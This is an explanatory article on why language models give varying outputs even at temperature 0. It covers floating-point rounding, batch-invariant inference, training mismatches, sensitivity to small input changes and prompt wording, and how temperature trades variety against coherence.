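If a model answers the same question in different ways, a forecaster can predict how often each answer will appear. This shouldn't be necessary at temperature 0, yet commercial services often answer identical requests differently even then. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to a specific cause and presents code that removes it. Engineers are tempted to accept the variation because language models are "probabilistic" anyway, an attitude the paper calls defeatism.

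### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits plus an exponent that sets the scale. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The computer rounds after every addition, so the total can depend on which numbers it adds first. He gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

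0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 10^20 changes nothing, and subtracting 10^20 then leaves 0. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the grouping can change the total. When He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, he got 102 different totals.

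Language models usually run on much coarser numbers. The common 16-bit format BF16 has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1.

### From a busy server to a different sentence

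A commercial server processes many requests together in a batch so that it can read the model's weights from memory once for all of them. The work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. For example, one core might add a hundred numbers, or five cores might add 20 each. The rounding differs between the two methods, so the totals may differ too.

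The number of people using a service therefore affects the batch size, which affects the order of additions and slightly shifts the logits. Usually this doesn't matter, because the top token's logit is well above the next one's. But if the top two are almost tied, the shift can swap them, and from then on the model continues a different text.

The GPU programs that a language model typically uses to compute its next token add numbers in the same order each time they repeat a calculation, though some other GPU programs do not. Many engineers give a simpler explanation for varying answers, that GPU cores run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, so their results get added in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how hardware affects models' answers, includes a version of this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab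 quotes. When the lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time, despite the parallel cores and the rounding. The result did change with the batch, because multiplying one row alone gave different numbers from multiplying the same row along with 2,047 others. Results also vary with the batch on servers that run on ordinary processors.

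To measure the effect on text, He's team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through the sentence about Feynman's birth, after "May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 went on to "Queens, New York" and 8 to "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 different texts, so at least 72 came from the other 992 and must have diverged at later near-ties. When the team used code that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

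A model's wording can change without changing its answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, again at temperature 0. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so the share of correct answers stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. Someone comparing average scores on this test would hardly notice the fault, but a customer whose problem was among the 33 could get a different answer depending on how busy the server was.

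### Keeping the order fixed

The fix is to make the computation batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same result whatever else the server is processing. Under the definition in *CoRun* (2026), the result must not depend on the request's position in the batch or on the number or content of the other requests. This is stricter than determinism, which requires the same result only when the whole batch is the same.

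Most operations in a transformer handle each number separately and need no repair. He's team had to change three that add up many numbers.

Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size using the sum of the squares of its entries. The repaired version gives each vector to a single core, which always adds the squares in the same order. Some cores are idle when the batch is small, and the team accepted the lost speed.

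Matrix multiplication consists of many separate sums. The repaired version divides the table of results into blocks and computes each block on one core, so that no sum is split between cores. It also uses one set of GPU instructions at every batch size, because different instructions can add numbers in different orders. In tests by He's team, this version was about 20 per cent slower than Nvidia's standard software.

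Attention is harder to repair because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and a server may process those tokens together or in several parts. The result for the 1,000th token has to be the same whether the server has just read the whole text or has stored the first 999 tokens from earlier steps. The repaired version puts stored and new tokens in one consistent layout before adding anything. Long texts still need several cores, so it also uses a constant group size when dividing the tokens among them. It always splits 1,000 tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might use four groups of 250 at one moment and a different number of groups at another.

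The team measured the slowdown in a separate test by having a model with 8 billion weights generate 1,000 short replies on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The first repaired version took 55 seconds, and another with faster attention took 42.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to want identical numbers. In this kind of post-training, a program called the sampler runs the model to write answers. A second program, the trainer, recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The usual method assumes that both programs get the same probabilities because they use the same weights. But engineers optimise the two programs for different jobs, so they can add numbers in different orders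 and get slightly different probabilities, as vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) explains. The trainer then in effect adjusts the model using answers that a slightly different model wrote.

In one test, He's team trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. When they ignored the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, the rewards collapsed partway through, at about the time the disagreement between the two programs jumped sharply. When they made the programs agree to the last bit, training went smoothly. It also went smoothly when they left the mismatch in place and corrected for it by weighting each token based on the probabilities the two programs gave it, so exact agreement was not necessary in this test.

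Xin and colleagues found that with standard software, the trainer exactly reproduced the sampler's probabilities for only 1 to 48 per cent of tokens. They then tried a training recipe that other researchers had already seen collapse. With the mismatch, the average reward fell from 0.73 at step 299 to 0.44 at step 500. Without it, the reward reached 0.84 by step 600. They ran each version once, on a fragile recipe, so the result shows that the mismatch can ruin training but not how often it does.

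Exact repeatability also helps developers check their work. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports two separate training runs with identical curves, using SGLang, another open-source program for running models. With this repeatability, if a developer changes one setting and the curve changes, the setting must be the reason.

### Other GPUs and longer answers

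Batch invariance deals with changes in load on one set-up, but researchers trying to reproduce each other's results often have different hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups, which measures how far results typically lie from their average. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 is a set of 500 problems. The first two models are reasoning models.

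| Model | AIME'24 accuracy (points) | AIME'24 answer length (tokens) | MATH500 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 9,190 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 9,349 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 211 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 119 | 0.9 |

The paper's summary gives the first row's figures as "up to 9% variation in accuracy and 9,000 tokens difference". That test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9.2 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1 point. The differences in length are harder to dismiss, and they matter to researchers who claim to have shortened a model's reasoning. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so there are many more near-ties in their outputs.

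In one of these near-ties, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another set-up, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. The gap between the two logits had shrunk by about 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 values from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step in one logit may have been enough to change which word ranked first.

Yuan and colleagues propose fixing this by using more precise numbers. In the 32-bit format FP32, the AIME'24 differences disappeared for all four models. On MATH500, the first model's text differed between set-ups on 2.2 per cent of problems, down from over 90 per cent. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so they built LayerCast, which stores most weights in 16 bits and converts each to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and with it texts differed on fewer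 than 3.4 per cent of problems.

They also recommend FP32 only to researchers who rely on a single greedy run, and advise those with enough computing power to sample many answers and report the average with error bars. They argue that hardware adds variation to these averages too, but the evidence on AIME'24 is mixed. With 64 samples per problem, the first model's average varied more between set-ups in FP32 than in BF16, which suggests that much of the variation was ordinary sampling noise.

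*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how close the two most likely tokens usually are. About 1 per cent of positions lie within 0.1 nats of a tie, or odds closer than about 1.1 to 1. In BF16, switching between types of Nvidia GPU typically shifts the gap between the two tokens by 0.063 nats. About 0.6 per cent of positions are that close to a tie, but only a shift in one direction can reverse their order, so roughly 0.3 per cent of tokens flip. Over 300 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is about 60 per cent. Across three models and four tests, Cooper and colleagues found that between 31 and 100 per cent of problems produced different text on at least two of three GPU types.

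LayerCast reduced this to about half a per cent or less. Its shift between two of the GPU types is much smaller, about 0.00002 nats, so the same calculation gives a 0.03 per cent chance of a flip in 300 tokens. Near a tie, ten times the precision means about a tenth as many flips, so only identical arithmetic removes them all.

Cooper and colleagues therefore combined FP32 with a fixed order of additions that is the same on every GPU. Their matrix multiplications gave exactly the same bits on all three types of GPU, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, no text differed. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem because they had left the attention software unchanged, but the final answer was the same.

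They also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2, one of the models they tested, includes the current date. When tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and up to 38 per cent of the texts differed for that reason alone.

### What repeatable output costs

In September 2025, the SGLang developers, who had built on the work of He's team, reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent for their deterministic mode. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) objects that one customer who needs repeatable output can slow down everyone else. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to run in the slower mode, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second.

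An alternative is to generate tokens the fast way and then check them in groups of a fixed shape, so that the system always adds numbers in the same order during the check. If a token doesn't match, the system returns to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests need no correction. The system runs the checks only when a user asks for determinism, so other users avoid the extra computation and can still get varied answers.

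*CoRun* and *BlockLock* (2026) instead keep the shape of the batch constant, so that standard software does not change its order of additions. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast GPU programs already add in a consistent order, but the order changes when the server switches between programs as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that control which program the server uses and fixes them in advance.

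The table gives the time each method takes relative to the same software without it. The tests used different models, hardware and loads, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable.

| Test | Method | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, one GPU | Its own repair | 1.62 |
| LMSYS, one GPU | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.34 on average |
| Xin and colleagues, one GPU | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.39–1.49 |
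| Xin and colleagues, four GPUs | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59–6.34 |
| Xin and colleagues, four GPUs | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83–10.3 |
| Xin and colleagues, four GPUs | Detent | 1.01–1.22 |
| *BlockLock*, groups of four requests | Fixed batch shape | 1.05–1.07 |

The one-GPU results for SGLang agree fairly well. The highest figures come from overloaded servers, where a slower method also makes requests wait longer in the queue. When Xin and colleagues matched the load to each system's capacity, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report. The low figures for Detent and *BlockLock* come from their own developers. Detent also has to be tuned to the expected traffic, and with the wrong settings it took up to four times as long as with the right ones.

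### What users can get in 2026

Anyone who runs an open model can now switch on deterministic output, but it isn't the default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode that its developers have verified on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The mode used to need recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs, but it now also supports older Nvidia GPUs and some from AMD and Intel. SGLang has a similar option, and both also work at temperatures above 0 with a fixed seed. When the SGLang developers released their mode, they recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In early 2026, Gond and colleagues still found little use of deterministic output beyond debugging and verification.

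The main commercial providers promise less. According to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" output with a fixed seed. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, promises only its best effort to make output repeatable and adds that longer replies are generally less repeatable. OpenAI may also be withdrawing the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer on OpenAI's forum reports that the company has marked the setting as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

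A service that adopted batch invariance would give repeatable answers only while its hardware and software stayed the same. He notes that a different GPU or software version may produce different numbers, even though each gives consistent results on its own. Spreading a model over more GPUs can also change the order of additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* proposes a fix for this problem, which it describes as unsolved by earlier batch-invariant software. With Detent, even retuning the system for speed can change the text, because the new settings may split the sums differently.

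Companies can also change the model itself. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, tells customers that the same seed produces the same tokens, but that "under-the-hood updates to the model" may change them. OpenAI's customers can use the system fingerprint to detect a change, but they can't undo it or check what it did to the weights. Reproducing an answer a year later therefore requires a copy of the weights and the same software and type of GPU, but most leading commercial models aren't available to download.

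## Whether a repeatable model is a predictable one

Batch-invariant software turned the 80 different replies about Richard Feynman into one. A company that also fixed the weights, hardware and seed could make each prompt always produce the same text, and so reproduce any answer it had already seen. Its ability to predict the answer to a new prompt would depend on how the output changes with the input. In some deterministic systems, the output changes so erratically that long-range forecasts fail, and several papers from 2026 argue that language models are among them.

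### How a fixed rule can defeat a forecast

Suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The rule involves no chance, so the same start always gives the same series. But if we start from 0.3001, the gap between the two series begins at 0.0001 and doubles at every step. After 12 steps the first series is at 0.8 and the second is at about 0.21.

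Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions and measure it with the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a very small gap grows:

d_t ≈ d_0 × e^(λt)

Here d_0 is the gap at the start and d_t is the gap after t steps. For the doubling rule, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. Small gaps shrink if the exponent is negative and grow if it is positive. Under the doubling rule, knowing the starting number ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps. Researchers usually call a deterministic system chaotic if its exponent is positive, its values stay within bounds and it never settles into a repeating pattern.

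A language model starts from the prompt, represented as vectors. A small difference between two nearly identical prompts can grow from layer to layer within one forward pass, and then from token to token as the model writes.

### What a tiny change does within one forward pass

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made small changes to a prompt's vectors and measured how far this moved the final vector, from which the model computes its logits. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two datasets, but GPT-OSS-20B on only 10 from each, mostly with 32-bit numbers.

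The effect depended on the size of the disturbance. Rounding erased the smallest disturbances, and the final vector stayed the same to the last bit. Somewhat larger ones survived the early layers and then grew along with the rounding errors. In this range the direction of the disturbance hardly mattered, even though the model should be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. With much larger disturbances, of size 0.1, direction mattered again, and the output responded to the actual change in the input. Islam and colleagues call the three ranges constant, chaotic and signal-dominated. The pattern persisted with 16-bit and 64-bit numbers, though the boundaries between the ranges moved.

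They also increased the disturbance in tiny steps and divided each change in the final vector by the size of the step. The median result was exactly 0 because most steps changed nothing, but a few caused jumps, so the means ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. These means can be large even when the vector barely moves. For example, if each step is 10^−12 wide and one step in a thousand moves the vector by 0.0001, the median is 0 and the mean is 100,000. The drift in their data was small, at most about 0.015 over a whole series of steps. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the smallest gap between the top two logits equalled the average gap to four decimal places, so the choice of token was not close to changing.

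The winning token is harder to predict when the top two are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", for which the top token normally has a clear lead, and altered its vectors until the top two logits were almost equal. They then varied the input in two directions on a grid with neighbouring points only 10^−10 apart. Between 15 and 16 per cent of neighbouring points had different winning tokens, and the grid was divided into roughly 800 separate patches. A single straight boundary between the two tokens would have separated at most half a per cent of neighbours. Near such a tie, knowing the input to nine decimal places may not be enough to predict which token wins.

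*Induced Numerical Instability* (Wong, Sun and Sinha, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by limited precision from sensitivity in the function the model has learned. It illustrates the second with a tiny network whose output is −2 tanh(4δ) when one input changes by δ. For small δ, the output is about eight times the size of the input change, and more precise arithmetic would give the same factor. One of Islam and colleagues' measurements includes both effects. They estimated that the model amplified one disturbance by a factor of more than 900, although the exact function could amplify it by at most 615. When they averaged 100 slightly disturbed runs, the rounding errors largely cancelled and the estimate fell to about 600. Most of the measured sensitivity therefore came from what the model had learned, and exact arithmetic would not have removed it.

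Wong and colleagues also made small changes to images that caused vision-language models to answer badly. Their method increases both kinds of sensitivity at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

### The token at which two texts part

A disturbance in the vectors changes the text only when it changes which token ranks first. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied this process in a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model under greedy decoding. They ran each prompt several times with slightly different disturbances and compared the texts.

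In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens. The gap between their vectors sometimes shrank while the tokens matched, which gives a negative exponent. At some point the disturbance changed a token. From then on the runs were processing different texts, and the gap rose sharply to its maximum.

Jaca and colleagues calculated how each part of the network contributes. A feed-forward layer can enlarge a small difference at every depth they measured, and attention can enlarge one too. Averaging the altered vectors adds no growth if the shares of attention that a head gives to earlier tokens stay fixed. But the difference also changes those shares, which makes the response non-linear.

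Normalisation has the opposite effect. It divides a vector by its size, so if an earlier layer has made the vector ten times larger, the disturbance passed to the next layer is ten times smaller. It also removes any part of the disturbance that only makes the vector longer or shorter, although that part survives in the residual stream, which bypasses the normalisation. A second model, with 3.8 billion weights, gave similar results.

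The combined effect within one forward pass was fairly orderly. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last layers. Doubling the initial disturbance roughly doubled its size in the middle layers, except when it was so small that 16-bit rounding dominated. The abrupt change came from the choice of a token, because a gradual change in the logits either changes which token is chosen or leaves it the same.

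To check that attention carries the disturbance forward, Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. The texts never diverged with a window of one token, but they diverged almost at once with very small windows. With medium windows, they often never diverged, because the disturbed prompt left the window while the tokens after it were still identical. With large windows, the texts diverged, but later than with very small ones.

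### Feeding back vectors instead of tokens

Some newer methods don't choose a single token at each step of the model's reasoning. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds the model an average of token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. With the probabilities from the earlier France example, the next input would be 0.637 times the vector for "Paris", plus 0.202 times the vector for "a", and so on. A tiny change in the probabilities then always changes the next input slightly, whereas choosing a single token could leave the input unchanged.

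Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified version of such a loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. At each step, the model reads the same short prompt followed by a single averaged vector, which is then replaced by the new average. Ordinary generation instead feeds back one specific token and keeps all the earlier ones. The text the model reads keeps getting longer, so it can't return to an earlier state and repeat exactly, as Jones's loop can.

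At some settings the smallest model's most probable tokens repeat "is it is it" indefinitely, and at others the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed vector that he added to the residual stream. On one map of such settings, 30 per cent passed his test for chaos, which required a positive exponent and no repetition over 300 steps. When he followed a random sample of these chaotic settings for 100,000 steps, 74 per cent never began to repeat. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 models he tested this way. At the largest exponents he found in models with 7 and 8 billion weights, a difference of one part in a million would grow to full size within 15 to 50 steps.

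Jones then ran 448 loops twice using 64-bit numbers, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 of 192 repeating ones. When he kept the shape of the computation fixed, all 448 loops gave exactly the same bits both times. The chaotic loops were therefore repeatable but still extremely sensitive to batching. The contrast between chaotic and repeating loops depends on high precision, because in BF16 almost all the runs diverged within two steps.

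Some of the loop's behavior was predictable despite the chaos. Near the settings where a repeating pattern disappears, the loop stays close to the old pattern for a while. Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how long this would last. His predictions were right to within one cycle in 42 of 48 cases. He is the paper's only author, and AI agents ran the experiments and drafted text under his direction. He has published the code and records so others can check the results.

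### How well the word "chaos" fits

Jones does not claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in the way his loop is. In the doubling example, every difference grows, however small, but in a language model that outputs tokens, rounding can erase a small difference, and one that survives may never change a token. Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly because the gap grew in jumps. They therefore prefer a simpler measure, the number of tokens before two texts first differ.

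A Lyapunov exponent is also a long-run average, but a forward pass is short. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, notes that models have between 6 and about 100 layers, so researchers can only measure how small differences grow over a limited number of steps. Because the context keeps growing, the full state never repeats, and a claim that a text has entered a loop can only describe its recent tokens.

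The experiments were also designed to find sensitivity. Islam and colleagues constructed their near-tie, and Jaca and colleagues chose disturbances large enough to make the texts diverge, so neither group's experiments show how often users meet such cases. Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding errors explain why teams of AI agents fail on 23 to 31 per cent of tasks in other researchers' studies, but they didn't test any such team. Jaca and colleagues made their token-by-token comparison on only one model, which is very small by current standards.

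Different texts may also give the same answer, as they usually did when Xin and colleagues varied the load on a server. Jones found something similar when he gave Qwen2.5-7B 256 school mathematics problems in batches of 16 and then of 8. With ordinary greedy decoding, 2.3 per cent of the final answers changed. With Soft Thinking, 21 per cent did, but the averaged vectors may not be the cause. When he fed back only the most probable token in the same set-up, 17.6 per cent changed, and he could not reliably distinguish the two rates. In that set-up, the model solved at most 30 per cent of the problems, compared with 89 per cent with ordinary greedy decoding.

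In three stronger reasoning models, nearly all the changed answers came from problems on which the model had reached its token limit. Among problems the models finished both times, changing the batch altered 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. Many different chains of reasoning evidently led to the same number. An open-ended request, such as one for advice or a plan, has no single result on which different texts would converge.

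Jones also checked whether chaos in his loop predicts mistakes in ordinary answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, the model was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic. The difference vanished when he accounted for the difficulty of the problems.

### When the user changes the wording

Replacing a single word in the prompt replaces a whole vector, which is a far larger change than any rounding error. A change that large should fall in the range where the model responds to its actual input, so fixing the order of additions won't remove its effect on the output.

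In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the symbols that separate parts of a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that this produced accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that the wording could change which model performed best. Another group measured a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wording for the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights.

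Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the scoring was responsible for much of this variation. Many tests are scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options or searching the model's reply for a fixed pattern, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. They gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and had another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the older scoring ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the 12 versions. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with that scoring and half a point with the judge. On mathematics problems, a conventional scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

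The largest gaps from earlier research are therefore probably due more to scoring than to the models. But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check the replies to 50 questions from each test. The table shows how many questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, for all 12 wordings under greedy decoding.

| Test | Model | Same verdict for all 12 wordings |
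|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Changing the wording hardly moved Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But on 7 of the 50 questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the wording.

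Hua and colleagues treat the 73 per cent as evidence of stability, which is fair for comparing models, but someone who needs one particular answer may see it differently. If only one of the 12 wordings gives a different verdict, switching between two wordings chosen at random has a one in six chance of changing the verdict. If the verdicts are split evenly, the chance is six in eleven. Since 27 per cent of questions had mixed verdicts, a single rewording would change the verdict on between 4.5 and 15 per cent of all questions.

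Some of these changes may not come from the wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade other models' output, points out that such a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Greedy decoding on ordinary software can also produce different outputs from the same prompt. Exactly repeatable output would help, because any remaining difference would have to come from the wording.

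Research from 2026 is mixed on whether rewording a prompt changes a model's answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Rewriting 262 of the questions, sometimes with the information reordered, produced no reliable shift in how often the models put the living being first, though this is again a result about averages. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites research in which some paraphrases of a political statement switched a model between agreeing and disagreeing. It also cites a finding that larger models are generally more robust, but that all the models tested remained sensitive to paraphrase and to the order of the answer options.

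Jones made a harsher change by putting the words of his loop's prompt in random order. He also tried prompts with a different mood, length or format. Chaos appeared with every prompt, but the chaotic settings for each new prompt overlapped those for the original by only 1 to 37 per cent. A map of the chaotic settings for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to those for another, at least for this kind of loop.

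For a forecaster, the size of these effects matters less than whether anyone can tell in advance which wording will cause trouble. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that instructions meant to be equivalent lead an LLM judge to systematically different verdicts, in ways its users can't predict. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a similar result for ordinary tasks. Even strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording, and it was often impossible to foresee which wording that would be.

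One partial remedy is to check the probabilities the model gives its chosen tokens. The healthcare paper also cites evidence that answers are more stable across wordings when these probabilities are high, so someone who has run one version of a prompt could use them to estimate how far to trust the answer to another version. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion to estimate the new output from the function's slope at the old input. The estimate is reliable only near the original input, and a reworded prompt may be too far away.

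### What an exact rerun can and can't tell us

A deterministic model gives the same output whenever it gets the same prompt, but this repeatability alone doesn't make its output for a new prompt predictable. Similar prompts usually get similar answers, which is why predictors based on the demands of a question can do much better than chance. But they only estimate the probability that the model will succeed, and removing the randomness from decoding doesn't enable them to predict the text of its answer.

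Repeatability is useful beyond debugging. A company can run a prompt in advance and rely on getting the same output later, provided nothing else changes. If its product uses only 200 fixed prompts, it can read all 200 answers before release. But if the prompts include a customer's own words, or even the date, the model may receive inputs that nobody has tried. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible prompts of just five tokens.

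Forecasting a model from its internals is also difficult. Jones argues that where his loop is chaotic, even a complete account of one forward pass wouldn't predict a long run, because that would require knowing the state to many more digits than a description in terms of a few features can supply. In ordinary generation, his argument applies mainly when the top tokens are nearly tied, since a tiny error in the description could then change the token chosen and everything after it. Otherwise, an approximate account might be good enough.

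The dependable way to learn what a deterministic model will write for a new prompt is still to run it. This research provides no shortcut to the exact output, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

Removing randomness doesn't guarantee that the next token is easier to guess. In the rainbow example, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces "light" 98.3 per cent of the time, so a forecaster who always says "light" will rarely be wrong. For Islam and colleagues' altered France prompt, greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic gives the same token on every run, but a forecaster who hasn't run that prompt or similar ones can do little better than guess.

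## How much variety temperature gives, and what it costs

A higher temperature spreads out the odds of the next token. People often describe temperature as a dial between reliable and creative answers, but the formula doesn't establish that the finished text will be more original at a high setting or more dependable at a low one. Researchers have to measure those effects. Their measurements suggest that the useful range is fairly narrow, and that within it temperature often changes the wording more than the ideas.

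### Why low settings can produce loops

Holtzman and colleagues compared several ways of generating text in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, and described problems with both too little and too much randomness. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts as it looks for the most likely complete one, got stuck in a loop. Top-k sampling at a temperature of 0.7, a common choice at the time, also became repetitive. Sampling from the full distribution produced the text that was hardest to understand, including an invented word, "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird.

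*DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, credits Holtzman and colleagues with showing that a repeated phrase becomes more probable each time it appears. Suppose a model has just finished a paragraph and gives a probability of 0.6 to starting it again and 0.4 to a single alternative. After one repeat, the probability of another is 0.9. Greedy decoding repeats the paragraph both times and, if the probability stays high, indefinitely. At T = 1, the model takes the alternative in 40 per cent of runs at the first opportunity and in 10 per cent of the remaining runs at the second. At T = 0.5, these figures fall to 31 and 1.2 per cent.

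The tendency to repeat comes from the model, and a low temperature removes the random word choices that would have broken the loop. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced this tendency to the training data, finding a strong correlation between repetition there and loops in the model's output. When they made the model ignore some of the repeated words during training, loops became much less common.

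Newer models can still repeat themselves. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that the second half of a long text from a smaller open model often turns into repeated phrases. Reasoning models are particularly at risk because their outputs are so long.

### Why high settings can produce nonsense

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that text becomes incoherent at high temperatures because the decoder picks unsuitable tokens too often. Each of these tokens is unlikely, but there are so many that the decoder often picks one.

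A simplified calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and, at T = 1, ten sensible tokens share 99.9 per cent of the probability equally, while the other 49,990 share the remaining 0.1 per cent.

| Temperature | Chance that a token is unsuitable | Chance of at least one in 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 1.3% | 73% |
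| 1.5 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 69% | almost 100% |

The model then reads any unsuitable token as part of the text it has to continue, so one bad draw can lead to others.

France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, saw this happen when they asked models to imitate American students describing five cities. From a temperature of about 1.6, some replies began normally and then drifted into strange symbols and fragments of other languages. This typically affected fewer than 5 per cent of replies from OpenAI's models, and the researchers discarded the clearly broken ones and asked again. They capped the temperature at 1.8 because too many replies broke down above it. Grok's advanced reasoning models broke down so often that the researchers used a version without reasoning.

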